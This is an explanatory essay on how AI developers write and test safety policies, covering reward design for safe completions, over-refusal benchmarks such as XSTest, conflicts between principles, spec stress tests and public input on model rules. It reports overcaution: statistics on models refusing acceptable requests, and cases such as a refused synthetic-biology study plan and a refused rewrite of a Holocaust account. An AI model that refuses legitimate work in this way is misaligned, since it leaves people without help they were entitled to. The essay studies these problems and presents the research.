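Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a general overview scores 0.7 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so training favours the overview. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative, so a refusal that offers such help can also score well.

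Yuan and colleagues say the model should be as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy. But multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores lets helpfulness make up for a mild violation. If the full answer had a safety score of 0.8, its reward would be 0.8, which is higher than the overview's. The dispute is then over how serious a borderline violation is, and a small change in the safety score can change which response the model learns to give.

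To isolate the effect of the new training, the researchers trained two models that differed only in safety method. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, although these differ in many other ways. Another model judged the responses to about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. In the controlled comparison, the new method improved safety on requests with an unclear purpose and kept it about the same on others. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on unclear requests and by 10 on malicious ones.

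The new method also raised helpfulness on malicious requests by more than a point on a four-point scale. But a bare refusal scores 1 on that scale, while a response that offers suitable alternatives, as the new method trains a model to do, can score up to 3. The result shows that the training worked as intended, but not that people with a malicious purpose found the alternatives useful.

GPT-5's remaining failures were less serious than o3's. The judge rated 15% of GPT-5's unsafe responses to biology requests as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 43% of o3's.

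OpenAI also had people compare responses to 2,000 requests related to illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each pair of responses. Their verdicts show whether people who hadn't seen the policy approved of the results. In the controlled comparison, they judged 90% of the new method's responses safe and 87% of the older method's. They found the new method's response more helpful in 53% of pairs and the older method's in 30%. They also tended to prefer the new method when weighing safety and helpfulness together.

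These results suggest that in many disputes over whether to refuse, most people prefer a compromise. But the reviewers were people with a good record on professional tasks, so they may not represent the public, although Yuan and colleagues suggest they do. OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own users' requests, which makes them hard for outsiders to repeat. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work on safe responses that explain and offer alternatives, and proposes keeping the decision to refuse while making the refusal more constructive.

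### Measuring over-refusal

A test of over-refusal needs requests that a model should answer, so somebody has to decide which requests are acceptable. XSTest, a widely used test, includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a Python process (a running computer program). Mu and colleagues removed 52 of its 250 acceptable requests because they fell outside the scope of OpenAI's example policy. A test like this therefore depends at least partly on the policy of whoever uses it.

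XSTest may also be too easy. The model trained on human labels refused only 4.5% of XSTest's questions, but it refused 15.3% of all the acceptable requests in the human evaluation, even though most of those came from XSTest. If both measurements counted refusals in the same way, the model must have refused roughly 40% of the acceptable requests from real conversations. A moderation tool had flagged those conversations, so the requests were probably closer to the borderline. A model could therefore have a low over-refusal rate on XSTest and still refuse many legitimate questions about sensitive subjects.

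More recently, in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined how twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI refused in scenarios where their responses differed most. OpenAI's o3 gave flat refusals much more often than the others, while Anthropic's Claude models usually explained their refusals. They also found clear mistakes. In one case, Claude 4 Opus refused to provide a study plan for synthetic biology because a separate safety filter blocked the answer, so a better reward model wouldn't have prevented the refusal.

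Because the researchers selected scenarios on which models disagreed, the study can't show how often these models over-refuse in ordinary use. The companies have since released newer models, so neither these results nor the 2024 percentages are estimates for current chatbots.

Partial answers make over-refusal harder to define. A simple count of refusals would treat a general overview as compliance. A virologist who needed the missing details might call it a refusal, while a biosecurity expert might say that nobody should get more than the overview. They would disagree about which details are acceptable, a question that was supposed to be settled before the test.

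### When principles conflict

A written policy usually has several principles, which can favour different responses. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) borrows the legal term "discretion" for the freedom this leaves to whoever applies the policy. A judge who uses discretion when two laws conflict has to give reasons that a higher court can review, whereas a rater normally records only a choice.

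The researchers measured discretion with 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each principle, GPT-4o chose which of two responses followed it better, or neither. The principles were in consensus if at least one favoured a response and none favoured the other, and in conflict if they favoured different responses. If none favoured either response, the principles gave no guidance. Principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of the pairs in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset.

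When the principles agreed, the human label went against them 29% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues go too far in calling these choices arbitrary, because HH-RLHF raters never saw the principles and any mistake by GPT-4o counts against the human. The researchers acknowledge that deciding whether a response follows even one principle can require discretion.

To compare priorities, they counted how often a judge sided with each principle on pairs where two principles conflicted. They turned these counts into a ranking of the principles, much as chess ratings turn wins into a ranking of players. The last column of the table shows the share of principle pairs that each judge ranked in the opposite order to the human raters. Identical rankings would give 0%, and unrelated ones about 50%.

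| Judge, on HH-RLHF | Choices against a consensus | Principle pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 29% | – |
| Llama-3 reward model | 22% | 14% |
| Mistral reward model | 23% | 21% |
| Llama-3 language model after RLHF | 67% | 71% |
| Mistral language model after RLHF | 9% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 53% |

The reward models learned most of the raters' priorities. The raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and low priority to helpfulness, obedience and free speech. GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek put more weight on supporting democracy and respecting human rights. The 1% for GPT-4o in the middle column means little, because GPT-4o also judged what each principle favoured.

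The results for the Llama-3 and Mistral language models are better evidence about using language models as judges than about how chatbots behave. The models' rankings were no closer to the raters' after RLHF than before, but RLHF may still have passed on the raters' priorities, because it trained the models to write responses and the experiment tested them on choosing between two. A model could learn to write what raters like and still be a poor judge. Llama-3 went against a consensus more often than random choice would, which suggests that it had trouble with the task.

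Some difference between rankings is also normal. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate human labels for overall preference, helpfulness and safety. Compared with the ranking based on overall preference, the helpfulness ranking reverses the order of 26% of principle pairs and the safety ranking reverses 32%. GPT-4o's ranking reverses 25% on the same dataset, so replacing the raters with GPT-4o changed the priorities about as much as asking the raters a different question.

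How a developer applies its principles can also create disagreement. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that its training method drew one principle at a time when judging responses. If two principles conflict on a pair of responses and training draws each equally often, half the labels would favor each response, even if the judge never made a mistake. The principle used for each label would be hidden context for the reward model.

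### Testing a specification with dilemmas

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a detailed rulebook for its models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, most of them connected with Anthropic, tested it because it was the only detailed public specification at the time. They reasoned that models trained on clear rules should behave alike, so if OpenAI's own models respond differently to the same request, the rules may have a gap.

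Researchers started with a list of more than 3,000 values and had language models write requests that set two of them against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising a company board that cloud computing will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. In another, a user wants an exciting story about 14-year-old shoplifters without a moral lesson. Twelve models responded to the requests, and a language model scored each response from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The scores varied substantially across the twelve models for more than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests.

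Three models from different companies then read the whole Model Spec and judged whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with it. The table shows majority verdicts on two samples of 1,000 scenarios.

| Scenarios | All five models complied | At least one failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Sample on which OpenAI's models disagreed | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

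The last column is the strongest evidence of a problem with the rules. When models give very different responses and none of them complies, there may be no compliant response. In one type of case, the Model Spec told models to assume that users have good intentions but also to avoid facilitating harm. Answering an ambiguous request could break the second rule, and refusing it could break the first.

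However, the five models also differ in size and ability, so they could disagree even about a clear rule. Difficult requests could also cause both disagreement and failure without any contradiction in the text. The researchers confirmed contradictions by reading examples, but they don't show how many of the failures those contradictions caused.

The judges' disagreements show more directly how much the text leaves open to interpretation. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48% of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 37% and o3 with 36%. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.42. People applying detailed hate-speech guidelines in Röttger and colleagues' experiment reached 0.78, though they were judging short posts rather than deliberate dilemmas.

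In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model refused. Gemini judged that the refusal complied with the Model Spec, which allows a model to push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests. Claude judged that it broke a rule that lets users transform their own material. In another case, a model wrote a science curriculum without evolution or climate change for a parent who objected to both. One judge found no false statements in it, but another rated the omission itself as inaccurate. No judge was consistently the strictest.

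Rules can also clearly forbid something without specifying what a good response would be. All five OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items for self-defence. Some then suggested legal ways to stay safe, while others offered nothing further. The judges said all five complied with the rules. A reward based only on compliance would score those responses equally, whereas the safe-completions reward would favour the more helpful ones.

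The study had no human verdicts on compliance, so we don't know whether people would agree with each other more often than the three judges did. Safety measures in the models that wrote the scenarios also blocked many dangerous topics, so serious biological and chemical risks are underrepresented. Rules about those risks may be clearer than the others.

### Asking the public

When values conflict, a company can ask the public which its rules should favor. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of several requests chosen because people might disagree about them. About a third of the participants lived in the US, and all could read English. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Model Spec.

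People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity.

The 80% figure measures agreement with GPT-5's reading of the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that another model might rank the responses differently, and that GPT-5's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its reading. That training could have raised the agreement rate, because GPT-5 may have filled gaps in the Spec with what people usually like. OpenAI released the participants' data, so outside researchers can test other readings.

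A reasoning model and a human researcher separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary account, OpenAI clarified its guidance on political content but didn't adopt proposals on tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI explains that people ranked individual responses without considering wider effects, such as large-scale political persuasion. That is a fair reason for caution, but the company still kept the final decision on the most disputed subjects. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views, and it focused on preferences that most of them shared.

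Anthropic had earlier let the public write the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, who proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable suggestions, leaving 275 statements. They had started the discussion with 21 statements of their own, which Buyl and colleagues later used as principles.

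Software divided the participants into two groups according to how they voted. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. If 90% of both groups agree, the score is 0.81. If 99% of one group and 50% of the other agree, it is about 0.50, even though average support is about 75%. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was about 0.72, which is roughly 85% support in each group if both support it equally.

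This rule protects a large group from being outvoted, but a smaller minority can still be outvoted. If 14% of each group strongly objects to a statement, its score is 0.74 and it passes. The rule also removes the statements that divide people most and keeps those that nearly everybody accepts, so the constitution gives little direct guidance on the most divisive disputes. Popular principles can also conflict in a particular case, and their individual scores don't show which should prevail.

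Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model might refuse. Anthropic ran the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, so the evaluation wasn't independent. The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

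### Rules that change

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as an evolving document that has changed substantially since its first version in 2024. OpenAI may since have removed a contradiction that researchers found in the 2025 text, and may have introduced a new one. Anthropic's constitution from the 2023 experiment likewise applies to that experiment, and not necessarily to the company's later models.

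Revisions also make progress harder to measure. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models followed the Model Spec significantly better than its best system had the previous May. It thought most of the improvement came from better training, but said policy changes might explain some of it. To separate these effects, an evaluator would have to judge the old and new models' responses against both versions of the Spec.

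Labels can also become outdated when a safety policy changes. Mu and colleagues trained one model on outdated safety data, and it refused too many acceptable requests. Adding rule-based rewards made it safer and reduced over-refusal by 10%. Developers can rewrite a rule and refit its weights within minutes, while collecting new human labels takes much longer. This speed also lets a company change what counts as harmful for all its users without consulting them.
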